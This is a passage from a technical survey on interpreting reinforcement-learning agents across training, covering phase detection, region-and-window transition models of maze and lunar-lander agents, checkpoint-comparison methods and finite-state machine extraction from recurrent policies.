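In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent whose stages are easy to describe. The agent had to find a piece of cheese in an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random cell in the rest. They measured regret, which is how far the agent's expected return falls short of the best possible.

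Regret stayed level for long periods and then fell quickly. On the first plateau, the agent moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was. On the next, it headed for the corner by a shortest path, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese was.

Elliott and colleagues defined these phases by hand after looking at many runs, then wrote a program to detect them. The program lists the agent's probability of taking each of the four actions in each of the 14,520 arrangements of agent and cheese. It measures how far this list is from the nearest policy that fits a phase's definition, and reports the phase if the distance is below 15% of the maximum. Moderate changes to this threshold made little difference to when the phases began. The method needs no recorded episodes because it uses action probabilities directly, but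 it is practical only when someone can list every state.

They trained 14 or 15 agents in each of 12 settings, varying how often the cheese was in a random cell and how heavily the agent discounted later rewards. The less an agent discounted later rewards, the longer it took to start heading straight for the corner. In two settings, no agent went through this phase, and in a third, some agents skipped it. So even in a small grid, the task alone did not determine the sequence of stages.

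Elliott and colleagues also tracked the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. They estimated it from the average rise in regret when they sampled weights near the trained ones. In 25 runs of one setting, it averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. They chose that setting because it most often produced both transitions, so such clear steps may be less common in other settings.

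The coefficient fell slowly during the last phase, although the policy hardly changed. A method that used only this coefficient to find stages might therefore report a late stage in which the agent did nothing new. The cheese task would be a good test of Bewley and colleagues' windows, since its phases are already known and some runs skip one. The recorded state would have to include both the agent's position and the cheese's, because the same move can lead towards the cheese in one episode and away from it in another.

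## Reading the fitted model: a maze and a lunar lander

Bewley and colleagues fitted regions and time windows to two agents, one finding its way through a maze and one learning to land a simulated spacecraft. They drew several kinds of chart from each fitted model. The charts are fairly easy to read, but each is useful for only one kind of question, and some can lead readers to conclusions that the data do not support.

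### The maze

The maze is a square with sides of length 10 and horizontal walls at y = 3 and y = 7. The agent has to get round the walls to reach a goal in the top-right corner. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for entering a penalty zone just below it. An episode ends when the agent enters either zone, or after 200 steps. The agent can move at most 0.25 along each axis per step, so crossing the square takes at least 40 steps.

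There are no other rewards, so an average of 0 over 20 episodes could mean that the agent ran out of time in all of them, or that it reached the goal in ten and entered the penalty zone in the other ten.

A tree diagram shows how the program divided the maze into 12 regions, and the branches leading to each region give its limits. The first split is at y = 3 and the third at y = 7, exactly where the walls are, and the gain in Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) peaks sharply at both heights. Bewley and colleagues conclude that the agent's changing ability to pass the walls was a major source of contrast. However, the penalty zone runs from y = 3 to y = 7 and the goal begins at y = 7, so the same splits also separate the zones. The walls are still the more likely explanation, because an episode ends as soon as the agent enters a zone, so few transitions involve one.

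Some of the smaller regions also make sense on a map of the maze. Region 6 covers a junction at the upper wall, where the agent has to turn sharply right. Region 8 covers part of the top edge, and late in training the agent learns to slide along this edge to the goal.

The first split in time falls at episode 397 of 750, and further splits produce ten windows. Several of the boundaries coincide with jumps or turns in the learning curve. Bewley and colleagues find this encouraging, since the program never used the reward. The evidence is weak, though, because the curve is noisy and has many jumps that a boundary could fall near. They also smoothed the curve over ten episodes on either side, which blurs the position of each jump. Placing nine boundaries at random many times would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

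A transition graph shows how the agent moves within one window. It has a circle for each region and an arrow for each transition between regions. Darker circles mark regions where the agent spends more time, and darker arrows mark transitions that make up more of the window's data. Bewley and colleagues compare windows 3 and 10. The graph for window 10 has fewer arrows and is less symmetric, which suggests that the agent now heads for the goal instead of wandering back and forth. The arrow from region 3 to region 6, which leads towards the goal, is darker than in window 3, while the arrow from region 9 to region 5, which leads away from the goal, is fainter. No arrow enters region 1, in the bottom-left corner, so the agent is there only when an episode starts there. It always leaves for region 5.

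An arrow may become fainter only because the agent visits the starting region less often. Suppose the agent moves to region 5 on 10% of its steps from region 9. If its time in region 9 falls from 8% to 2% of the total, this transition falls from 0.8% to 0.2% of the data and its arrow becomes much fainter. In the maze, the agent spent less time in region 9 as training went on, so this could explain at least part of the change.

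The visitation chart has one bar for each window, split to show the share of time the agent spent in each region. At first the agent spread its time fairly evenly. Later it spent more time in region 4 and less in regions 2, 7 and 9, while its time in region 3 hardly changed. The chart also shows two temporary failures, when time in region 1 rose because the agent got stuck in the bottom-left corner.

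These bars measure time, so a few bad episodes can have a large effect. Suppose a window contains 30 episodes. In three of them the agent sits in the corner for all 200 steps, and in the other 27 it reaches the goal in 50 steps without visiting the corner. The corner then takes up 600 of 1,950 steps, or 31% of the bar, although the agent gets stuck in only 10% of the episodes.

An outbound-probability chart shows where the agent goes next from one chosen region. Its bars are conditional probabilities, so they do not depend directly on how often the agent visits that region. Bewley and colleagues drew this chart for region 6, the junction at the upper wall. Over training, moves to region 4 came to dominate, which indicates that the agent learned to turn past the wall. Moves to region 11 briefly became more likely in window 6, when the agent often got stuck below the wall.

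### The lunar lander

The lander agent controls a main engine and a side engine and tries to set the craft down gently between two flags. It loses 100 points for crashing or drifting out of bounds. It acted at random for the first 250 episodes and learned over the next 250. The fitted model has 12 regions and 6 windows.

The program placed all the boundaries in time after learning began, so it raised no false alarms among the random episodes. This check is useful, but it does not show that the later boundaries are in the right places or that the program found every important change. A similar check is not possible for the maze data, which have no random stretch.

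The lander has eight variables, so its regions do not fit on a single map, and Bewley and colleagues describe them in words. Most of the splits concern sideways position or motion. The first is near the centre line, and others are near 0.1 and 0.2 on either side of it, with the flags at 0.2. Regions 2 and 5 are low and central, on the right and left of the centre line, and are labelled as correct landings. Such labels make the charts much easier to follow, but they can be too broad. Unless a region's limits include speed, a craft that hits the pad too hard falls in the same "landing" region as one that touches down gently.

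The visitation chart shows that the craft spent most of window 1 drifting out from the centre, in regions 3 and 4. Time in the landing regions then increased, while time in the others rose and fell before settling. The transition graphs show that, on the left-hand side, the craft at first moved left while tilted too far over, and later drifted left more slowly through regions 10, 7 and 1. For a short period the agent largely stopped approaching from the left. It finally settled on landing in region 5, often after a curved approach through region 1 or 7.

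By then the agent was scoring about 150 points per episode. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation for the current version of the task, sets the standard for a solution at 200 points, so the agent had learned to control its descent but still fell short.

The outward drift in window 1 may simply be how an uncontrolled craft moves. Bewley and colleagues write that it was "rapidly unlearnt", which implies that the agent had first learned it, but window 1 includes all 250 random episodes, during which the agent had not learned anything. According to Gymnasium's documentation, each episode starts with a random push to the craft, and the side engines fire only when the throttle is more than halfway in either direction. If the random policy chose throttle settings evenly, it fired left and right equally often and did nothing consistent to counter the push.

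The model supports the narrower claim that the craft drifted outwards less often after window 1. One could test whether the agent ever learned to drift by putting a boundary at episode 250 by hand and comparing the random episodes with the first learning episodes. If the craft drifted more once learning began, the agent may have picked up a habit that it later lost.

### A typical episode for each window

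Probabilities can be hard to picture, so Bewley and colleagues also pick out one real episode to represent each window, which they call its prototype. Let x_t be the region the agent is in at step t, L_i the number of transitions in episode i, and P_w(x′|x) the probability in window w of moving from region x to region x′. The prototype is the episode in the window with the highest value of

(1/L_i) Σ_t log P_w(x_{t+1}|x_t)

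This is the average log-probability of the episode's transitions. For example, take the ten episodes of checkpoint A in the room with the pillar, using the three regions found earlier and leaving out failed attempts. From the west column, A stays in the column with probability 16/26, moves to the top row with probability 8/26 and moves to the south-east region with probability 2/26. An episode along the north route stays in the column twice, moves to the top row, and then stays in the top row, which has probability 1. Its score is

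(2 log 0.615 + log 0.308 + log 1)/4 ≈ −0.54

The same calculation gives −1.12 for the south route, so the prototype for A is an episode along the north route, as expected.

Dividing by the number of transitions keeps long episodes from scoring badly just because they are long, but it can favour them instead. If the agent stays put with probability 0.95 in every region and moves on to the next with probability 0.05, an episode that crosses four boundaries scores −0.29 if it takes 50 steps and −0.11 if it takes 200. The slower episode scores higher because a larger share of its transitions are the likely ones, in which the agent stays put. A prototype lander may therefore hover for longer than most, so comparing its episode length with the window's average is a useful check before treating it as typical.

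### Matching an episode to a window

The same probabilities can show which windows an episode resembles while it is still in progress. Bewley and colleagues call this a posterior analysis. The score of window w after t steps is

log ρ_w + Σ_{t′=0}^{t−1} log P_w(x_{t′+1}|x_{t′})

where ρ_w is again the window's weight. They plot each score minus the score of the window that the episode really came from. A line above zero means that another window fits the episode better so far.

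In the room, suppose A and B are two equally weighted windows and the agent takes the north route. Each of its first three moves is 2.15 times as likely under A's model as under B's, so the probability of A rises from 50% to 68%, 82% and then 91%. The correct figure is 80% from the first move onwards, because A and B differ only in how often they go north from the starting corner. The model counts the later moves as further evidence because it merges the whole west column into one region. Merging regions can therefore make posterior probabilities too extreme.

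For the lander, Bewley and colleagues analyse an episode from window 1 that ended in a crash at step 66. The important transitions were these:

| Step | Transition | Windows it rules out | Windows left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Region 6 to region 4 | 3, 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 6 |
| 66 | Region 4 to end of episode | 6 | 1 and 2 |

A transition that never occurs in a window's data rules that window out, because its estimated probability there is zero. At step 47, just before the craft moved from region 8 to region 6, window 3's score was at its highest relative to window 1's. Two transitions later, window 3 was ruled out. The crash ruled out window 6 because no episode in that window ended in region 4. Of the two windows left, window 1 was more probable than window 2. Bewley and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the left in window 2, since the craft in this episode was on the right.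 The starting weights also affect the comparison, so the comparison would be worth repeating with equal weights.

Ruling out a window completely is often too strong. Suppose a window contains 50 steps from region 6, none of which go to region 4. If the true probability of that move were 5%, a sample of 50 would contain no examples about 8% of the time. A common remedy is to add a small amount, such as half a count, to every possible destination. With 13 destinations (12 regions and the terminal state), the estimate becomes 0.5/56.5 ≈ 0.9% instead of zero. An observed move from region 6 to region 4 then counts heavily against the window without excluding it.

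The true window also has an unfair advantage. Its probabilities are estimated partly from the episode under analysis, so every transition in that episode has occurred in the window at least once and cannot rule the window out. Leaving the episode out of the estimate would remove this advantage.

A counterfactual review takes one transition and calculates how the scores would have changed if the craft had gone somewhere else. If the crashing lander had moved from region 8 to region 10 or 11, both on the left, or if the episode had ended in region 8, the probability of window 1 would have fallen to zero. In a successful landing from window 6, window 2 remained the most probable until step 164, when the craft touched down by moving from region 12 to region 5. If it had moved to region 11 and kept hovering, window 2 would have stayed possible and window 6 would have been ruled out. The review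 is useful for finding the moment when two stages of training differ, but it does not show whether the craft could have made the other move from where it was, or what would have happened next. Testing that would require restarting the simulation from that moment and trying different engine settings.

### From what changed to why

The fitted model estimates which transitions became more or less frequent. An analyst's explanation of why they changed is a further hypothesis, and such hypotheses often go untested. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers interpret saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

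Atrey and colleagues then tested several explanations by changing the games. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as prominent in the maps as the player's character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. They altered the displayed score in four ways. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same, so the maps could not show how much the agent relied on the score. They recommend finding hypotheses with saliency maps and testing them with experiments.

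The same advice suits transition models. Several of the patterns in the maze and lander have an obvious explanation that someone could test.

| Pattern in the model | Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Maze splits fall at y = 3 and y = 7 | The agent's ability to pass the walls changed | Move the goal and penalty zones, train again and refit the regions |
| The lander spends more time in regions 2 and 5 | The agent learned to land | Count landings and crashes in each window |
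| The lander favours the left in window 2 | The agent learned to prefer the left | Train with other random seeds and start with mirrored pushes |

The left-hand bias needs careful interpretation because the simulator may not be perfectly symmetric. Gymnasium lists a bug in which the position of the side engines on the craft changes with its angle, so the turning force does too. The bias could come from this bug, chance in a single training run, or both.

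The brief rise in moves from region 6 to region 11 in the maze could also have more than one cause. The agent may have learned to turn right too early, before it had cleared the upper wall. Or its policy may have been sound, and random exploration during training may have pushed it off course. To test this, one could load a checkpoint saved in window 6, switch exploration off, and start the agent at several points in region 6. If it still turned too early, the policy would be at fault.

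## Finding where two checkpoints choose different actions

Someone who has already chosen two checkpoints can compare them without modelling their transitions. They give both policies the same recorded states, note each policy's preferred action, and look for a pattern in the states where the actions differ.

Most methods for finding where two checkpoints choose different actions come from work on classifiers. Nair, Mattetti and colleagues point out in *What Changed?* that a retrained model can differ from its predecessor on some groups of cases while its overall accuracy stays the same. A policy that chooses from a short list of actions is also a classifier, with states as inputs and actions as outputs, so the same methods apply.

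Comparing only preferred actions can exaggerate small changes and miss large ones. The preferred action may change if the probability of going north falls from 51% to 49%, but it stays the same if that probability rises from 51% to 99%. An alternative that measures the size of the change is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two checkpoints' action probabilities, which is 0.6 for A and B in the starting corner. Continuous actions need a threshold, such as counting two throttle settings as different if they are more than 0.2 apart.

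### Rules that describe disagreement

Suppose two checkpoints of a lander choose different actions in 120 of 1,000 common states. The rule "height below 0.3 and tilted left" covers 100 of the states, and the checkpoints disagree in 90 of those. The rule's precision is 90/100 = 90%, and its recall, the share of all disagreements that it covers, is 90/120 = 75%.

The other 30 disagreements are spread over 900 states, a rate of 3.3%, and some of them may be churn. Schaul and colleagues found so much churn after a single update that 120 disagreements in 1,000 states would not be remarkable. The total is less informative than the fact that 90 of the 120 share a simple description.

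Accuracy is a poor measure here. The rule classifies 96% of the states correctly, but predicting that the checkpoints never disagree would already be correct for 88%.

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) finds such rules with a method called DeltaXplainer. It pools the two models' training data and labels each case 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree. It then fits a decision tree to the labels, turns each leaf that predicts disagreement into a rule, and merges repeated tests on the same feature, so that "above 10, at least 30 and at most 50" becomes "between 30 and 50". The user sets only the minimum number of cases per leaf.

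To test the method, Rida and colleagues altered the later part of a dataset, then trained one model on the first part and a second model on the whole dataset. The alterations were adding noise to some features, shuffling feature values, or shifting some features by a large fixed amount. The table gives averages over ten runs on electricity-pricing data, with each leaf holding at least 1% of the cases.

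| Alteration | Precision | Recall | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Shuffling | 57% | 51% | 30.3 |
| Large shift | 86% | 82% | 7.5 |

DeltaXplainer worked well when the disagreements were concentrated in a few places. Shuffling scattered them, and removing the limit on leaf size then produced about 550 rules without improving precision. With added noise, raising the minimum leaf size to 2.5% left an average of half a rule per run, so many runs produced no rules even though the models differed. An empty list of rules is therefore weak evidence that two checkpoints behave alike.

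The rules also depend on which cases are in the data. In an example about loan applications, Rida and colleagues shifted the applicants' age, salary and education level. One of the four resulting rules correctly describes where the two models differ, but it covers only applicants over 129, so it will never apply to a real applicant.

DeltaXplainer was designed for tabular data and models with two possible outputs. The two-output restriction is easy to relax, because "agree or disagree" is a two-way label however many actions there are. Rida and colleagues did not test whether people find the rules useful, and list this as future work.

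### One tree for both checkpoints

A disagreement rule shows where two checkpoints choose different actions, but not which action each one chooses. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a joint surrogate tree that imitates both models. The tree uses the same tests for both models near the top and separate branches where they differ.

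At each step, the algorithm looks for the single split that does most to sort both models' outputs. In general, it can separate the branches when

I₁ + I₂ ≤ α I₁₂

Here I₁ and I₂ are the impurities left by the best split for each model alone, and I₁₂ is the total impurity left by the best shared split. With α = 1 the branches always separate immediately, which gives two unrelated trees, and smaller values favour sharing. Haldar and colleagues used a simpler condition in their experiments that strongly favours sharing. The branches separate only when at most one more split is needed to sort at least one model's outputs perfectly.

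We can apply this to the preferred moves of A and B in the room with the pillar, using the states from ten episodes of each. The tree first separates the top row, where both go east, and then the middle row, where both go north. In the bottom row, a single test at x = 2.5 sorts B's moves perfectly, so the tree splits into separate branches for A and B. From west to east, A's branch gives north, east and north for the three cells, and B's gives east, east and north, so they differ only in the starting corner.

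A tree fitted to disagreement alone would find the same corner with two tests, x below 1.5 and y below 1.5. The joint tree is larger, but it shows that A goes north from the corner while B goes east, and that they agree everywhere else.

Haldar and colleagues tested the method on 13 tabular datasets, with two pairs of models for each. Joint trees needed about 21 rules on average to describe the differences, compared with 337 for separately fitted trees. The joint trees had almost the same precision, but their recall was about 23% lower in relative terms.

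The advantage of joint trees over a tree fitted directly to disagreement is less clear. Haldar and colleagues report that joint trees improved the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by 90% on average. Most of this improvement comes from one credit dataset, on which the direct tree scored only 0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.82 for the lander rule above. Of the 18 pairs compared, the joint tree scored higher on 11, lower on 6 and the same on 1. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

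The direct tree did particularly badly when disagreement was rare, because most of its leaves then contained more agreement than disagreement and so produced no rules. When models disagreed on more than half the cases, it usually did better than the joint tree at shallow depths. The joint tree therefore seems better suited to neighbouring checkpoints, which often disagree on few cases, but neither method is dependable for small, scattered differences. For two models that disagreed on 6% of tic-tac-toe positions, the joint tree reached only 16% precision and 11% recall.

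Haldar and colleagues' method can refine a joint tree by splitting only the leaves that contribute to a predicted disagreement. One round of refinement raised precision by 11% on average and lowered recall by 15%, so it suits someone who would rather miss a difference than report a false one. Like other decision trees, the method needs readable features, which rules out raw images and text.

Separate sets of rules can still be useful if one compares only the features they mention. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) extracted rules from Pac-Man agents trained with two algorithms, DQN and PPO. The PPO agents played recklessly and often ran into dangerous ghosts. Their rules mentioned ghosts about as often as the DQN agents' rules did, but seldom mentioned whether a ghost was in its harmless, "scared" state. The evidence is suggestive, although the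 DQN and PPO rules came from slightly different procedures.

### Whose states to compare

How often two checkpoints disagree depends on which checkpoint's visited states are used to compare them. Suppose checkpoint C behaves exactly like A except in the south-east corner, where it keeps pushing against the east wall. Episodes stop after 100 steps, and we again leave out failed attempts. A passes through that corner in 20% of episodes, and the corner accounts for 5% of its moves. C reaches the corner equally often but stays there for 98 steps, so the corner accounts for 196 of every 232 moves, or 84%. A and C therefore disagree in 5% of the states A visits and 84% of the states C visits, counting repeat visits.

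Both figures are correct. The first helps show how C would have acted in A's place, and the second how much of C's own behaviour A would not have chosen. It is better to report them separately than to pool the states, because the pooled figure would depend on how long each checkpoint's episodes last.

A fixed dataset allows every pair of checkpoints to be compared on the same states. *SR-Reward* (2025) uses one to compare two policies that control a simulated robot hand opening a door, one trained on the true reward and the other on a reward learned from demonstrations. Their average returns were similar, and so were plots of the actions they proposed on observations from 50 recorded episodes. However, a fixed dataset may omit states that a new checkpoint has begun to visit. If the recorded agents always took the north route, the dataset would contain no state from the south-east corner,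 so A and C would appear identical.

Sampling evenly from the whole state space avoids this gap but adds many states that no checkpoint reaches, such as a lander flying upside down at high speed. Disagreements in those states may matter if the agent will later face unfamiliar conditions. Otherwise, they mostly reflect parts of the policy that training did little to shape.

### Weighing disagreements by their consequences

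Checkpoints A and B disagree in the starting corner, where each makes 25% of its moves, but this doesn't affect their returns. A and C disagree in only 5% of A's states, yet C fails in a fifth of its episodes. Counting disagreements would rank the difference between A and B as larger, although the difference between A and C matters more for results.

One remedy is to weight each disagreement by the value lost. Let V_A(s) be the return that A expects from state s, and Q_A(s,a) the return from taking action a first and then following A. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, states that

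J_C − J_A = E_C [ Σ_t (Q_A(s_t,a_t) − V_A(s_t)) ]

where J is a checkpoint's expected return and E_C is an average over the episodes that C produces. Terms where C takes A's preferred action need not be zero if A acts partly at random, but the sum over a whole episode always averages to the difference in return.

In the south-east corner, pushing the wall once and then following A lowers the return by 1 point. A is there once in every five episodes, so averaging this loss over A's states gives a difference of only 0.2 points per episode. But C keeps pushing until it can no longer reach the goal in time. Its return in those episodes is −100 instead of 6, so the average loss is 0.2 × 106 = 21.2 points. The formula gives this figure only when applied to the states that C visits, which is a good reason to include the later checkpoint's states when explaining a change in return.

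*Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how to estimate differences between policies from little data. Exploring only the states where two policies choose different actions takes fewer samples. The paper proves that when the environment's transitions are unknown, learning the differences alone is almost enough, but one must also learn how a single policy behaves. For a series of checkpoints, this suggests studying one reference checkpoint thoroughly, then sampling the others mainly in states where they choose different actions from it.

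The alternative is to let both checkpoints continue from a disagreement and see how far apart they end up. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) does this in a simulator. One agent, the Leader, controls the episode, and at each step the program checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. If the actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for a fixed number of steps, then the program restores the earlier state and the Leader continues. The agents later swap roles because the Leader determines which states the comparison covers.

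Amitai and Amir score each disagreement by comparing the last states of the two branches:

importance = |V(last state of Leader) − V(last state of Disagreer)|

V is the sum of the two agents' estimates of a state's value, after rescaling each agent's estimates to run from 0 to 1. If the agents value the Leader's last state at 0.9 and 0.7 and the Disagreer's at 0.4 and 0.5, the importance is 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place, the importance is 0.

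This would give the change from A to B no importance, since both routes are equally good. If a crate in the south-east corner is a concern, it therefore helps to also measure how far apart the branches travel, for example by counting the steps on which they are in different regions. A large separation with little loss of value indicates a change of habit.

The method would also miss the fault in C. Amitai and Amir make both agents take their preferred action at every step, so A and C would always go north from the starting corner and never reach the cell where they differ. Starting some episodes from states the checkpoints reach only occasionally would fix this.

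Value estimates are also a weak point, because they come from the agents themselves and an early checkpoint's estimates may be badly wrong. If a simulator is available, one can run each branch to the end several times and compare the actual returns instead.

In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) use similar branches to separate differences in ability from differences in preference. They attribute a disagreement to preference if both agents are confident in their choices, assign similar values to the starting state, and assign similar values to their respective end states. In their driving task, one agent might merge behind another car for safety while the other agent speeds up and merges in front.

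Their measure of confidence can rise between checkpoints simply because the agent's value estimates have grown. It applies the softmax function, which turns numbers into probabilities, to each agent's estimates of the value of its actions. If two actions have estimated values of 1 and 2, the confidence is 73%. If training multiplies both values by ten, the confidence rises above 99.9%, although the preferred action has not changed.

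### Showing disagreements to people

Amitai and Amir turn the five most important disagreements into short videos that show both agents starting from the same situation. They compare these videos with HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that makes a separate video of each agent's most important moments. If two agents act alike in those moments, their HIGHLIGHTS videos may look the same even though the agents differ elsewhere.

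In the first study, 74 people watched videos of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. Each person saw one type of video and chose the better player in each of three pairs of agents.

| Agent | Training episodes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Limited vision | 2,000 | 55,000 |
| Mid-range | 1,000 | 50,000 |

People who saw disagreement videos chose correctly more often for all three pairs, and every difference was statistically significant. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the expert was indecisive, possibly because one clip showed it jumping back and forth between logs. The disagreement group also saw more footage, because each of its two videos per pair showed both agents, and this may explain some of its advantage.

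Amitai and Amir describe the expert and the mid-range agent as separately trained agents and used only their final policies, so the study did not compare checkpoints of one run. Like two checkpoints, the agents had the same rewards and differed in how long they had trained, but the expert scored more than twice as much. Whether the videos would help people tell apart two checkpoints with equal scores remains untested.

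The second study is closer to that problem because its 45 participants judged style instead of skill. They watched cars trained to prefer different things, such as speed or distance from other vehicles, and chose which car showed a given trait more strongly. Each person saw both disagreement and HIGHLIGHTS videos. Disagreement videos did significantly better for one of the two pairs of cars, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Disagreement videos did somewhat worse on one question about the other pair, but the difference wasn't significant.

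Videos may work better when shown with numbers. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, adapted the method to a single agent. Their "contrastive highlights" show what happens after the agent's chosen action and what would have happened if it had taken its second choice and then continued as usual. They also tested reward decomposition, which breaks down the expected return of each action into parts, such as points for speed and for safety. In two studies, with 90 and 50 participants, people judged an agent's priorities more accurately with both explanations than with either alone.

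Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations worked. In both of Amitai and Amir's studies, disagreement videos did not make people more confident or satisfied, even in the Frogger task, where the videos clearly improved their answers. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) found that 75.5% of participants preferred written summaries of an agent's behaviour to explanations based on demonstrations. Written summaries would be a convenient way to report changes between checkpoints, but a preference for them does not show that readers understand the changes better.

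## Modelling the network's hidden state across checkpoints

The comparisons so far describe what an agent does in each situation. Two agents whose networks have memory can look the same in these comparisons even though they reach their decisions differently.

In the earlier room with the key, suppose each episode starts in the middle cell of the north wall. The agent, which can sense only its own cell, should fetch the key from the west corner, then go back east through the middle cell to the goal. Not counting failed attempts, an agent that remembers whether it has the key needs three moves. An agent without a memory might choose west or east at random in the middle cell and turn back at the corners, which takes seven moves on average. Yet both agents leave the middle cell to the west half the time and to the east half the time, so the Markov chain's row for that cell is the same for both.

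Adding a column for the key would separate the two cases, but only if the modeller already knows that the key matters. Even then, the column would show only what the agent has. To find out what its network has stored, one can build a finite-state model from the network itself.

### From a recurrent network to a small machine

At each step, a recurrent network combines its memory, a list of numbers called the hidden vector, with features of the current observation. The result is a new hidden vector, which determines the action. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such a network into a Moore machine. This is a finite list of states, each with its own action, plus a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation. The agent that remembers the key needs only two states, and starts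 in state 1:

| Current state | Next state if it sees the north-west corner | Next state if it sees the middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (go west) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (go east) | 2 | 2 |

To extract a machine, Koul and colleagues first run the policy and record its hidden vectors and observation features. They then train a separate autoencoder on each set, which is a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Each unit in the narrow layer can only be −1, 0 or 1, so every vector gets a discrete code. Rounding to these values gives no useful gradient, so during training they pass the gradient through as if there were no rounding.

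A narrow layer of 64 units allows 3⁶⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁰ codes, but very few occur. In the Atari experiments, the number of memory codes in use ranged from 1 to 2,621.

Next, they insert both autoencoders into the network, so only the reconstructed vectors pass through. If performance drops, they fine-tune the network to reproduce the original's action probabilities. This produces a working policy they can score, whereas earlier methods fitted a separate machine that only approximated the network.

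Koul and colleagues then run this policy and fill in the transition table by recording the old memory code, observation code, new memory code and action at each step. A standard algorithm then minimises the machine by merging states that lead to the same actions whatever the agent sees next. They also merge observations that have the same effect in every state.

They tested the method on three small tasks for which they knew the correct machine. One required no memory, one required counting steps without any useful observations, and one required both memory and observations. The method recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 trials. In the other trial, the policy was 98% accurate and its machine had 50 states instead of 10.

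The table shows their results for six Atari games. It gives the best-scoring machine for each game, and the smallest one where several tied.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
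| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

In Pong, each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the machine needs no memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines have a single observation, so their actions do not depend on the screen. The Freeway agent always goes up, and the Bowling agent makes an opening series of moves and then repeats a loop. This would be hard to notice by watching the Bowling agent play.

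The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, for example, the player must press a button to continue after clearing the first board. The machine never pressed it, so the game timed out. Comparing checkpoints could go wrong in the same way, because a skill the agent has just learned may appear in few of the recorded episodes.

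The number of states is also an unreliable measure of change. One test task was to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. With 16 units in the narrow layer, the extracted machine had 4 states and was always right. With 8 units, it had 115 states and was right 96% of the time. A jump from 4 states to 115 between two checkpoints might therefore reflect a worse autoencoder rather than a more complicated policy.

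### What minimising hides

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) found that minimal machines were a poor guide to how a policy works. A single state in the Pong machine covered frames that looked completely different to a person. Minimising preserves the actions but can merge states with different meanings.

Gaps in the transition table probably make this worse. Before minimisation, the Pong machine above had 373 memory codes and 372 observation codes, which gives 138,756 combinations, and a recording covers few of them. The minimising algorithm is designed for incomplete tables and can fill the gaps in whatever way allows the most merging. Two states with the same action can therefore merge only because the recording never showed them responding differently to the same observation.

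Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine instead and simplify only the way it is drawn. They replace each unbranched chain of states with one arrow and combine parallel arrows between two states. They unroll loops the agent goes through only once per visit, and collapse the start and end of a game, when actions have no effect. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

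Functional pruning then tests whether each decision matters. It removes the branches at a decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the agent down the most common branch instead. If the agent maintains its score, the branch stays removed. The table gives results for the larger of the two autoencoder sizes tested.

| Task | States in full machine | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States in minimal machine |
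|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 11 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Lunar lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 |

The Boxing result shows how misleading minimising can be. The full machine was a fixed sequence of moves with no decision points, but all 14 states of the minimal machine were decision points. This may be why Koul and colleagues, who studied minimal machines, concluded that their Boxing policy used both memory and the screen. Because the games were deterministic, the screen showed how far the sequence had got, so a fixed sequence could look like a series of reactions to the screen.

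In Pong, the simplified diagram had one decision point, which led to three possible loops. The agent reached it once per round, and the choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Pruning left a single loop, and the agent still got a perfect score. Every Atari policy tested could be pruned to a fixed sequence in this way without losing points.

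When comparing checkpoints, the simplified diagram without pruning is a better record of what each one does, because pruning removes branches based only on score. Suppose an agent's choice between north and east in the starting corner of the original room depended on some irrelevant detail. Both routes give the same return, so pruning would remove the less common one. An 80/20 split would become 100/0, and the diagram would no longer show that the agent sometimes gets stuck behind a crate in the south-east corner.

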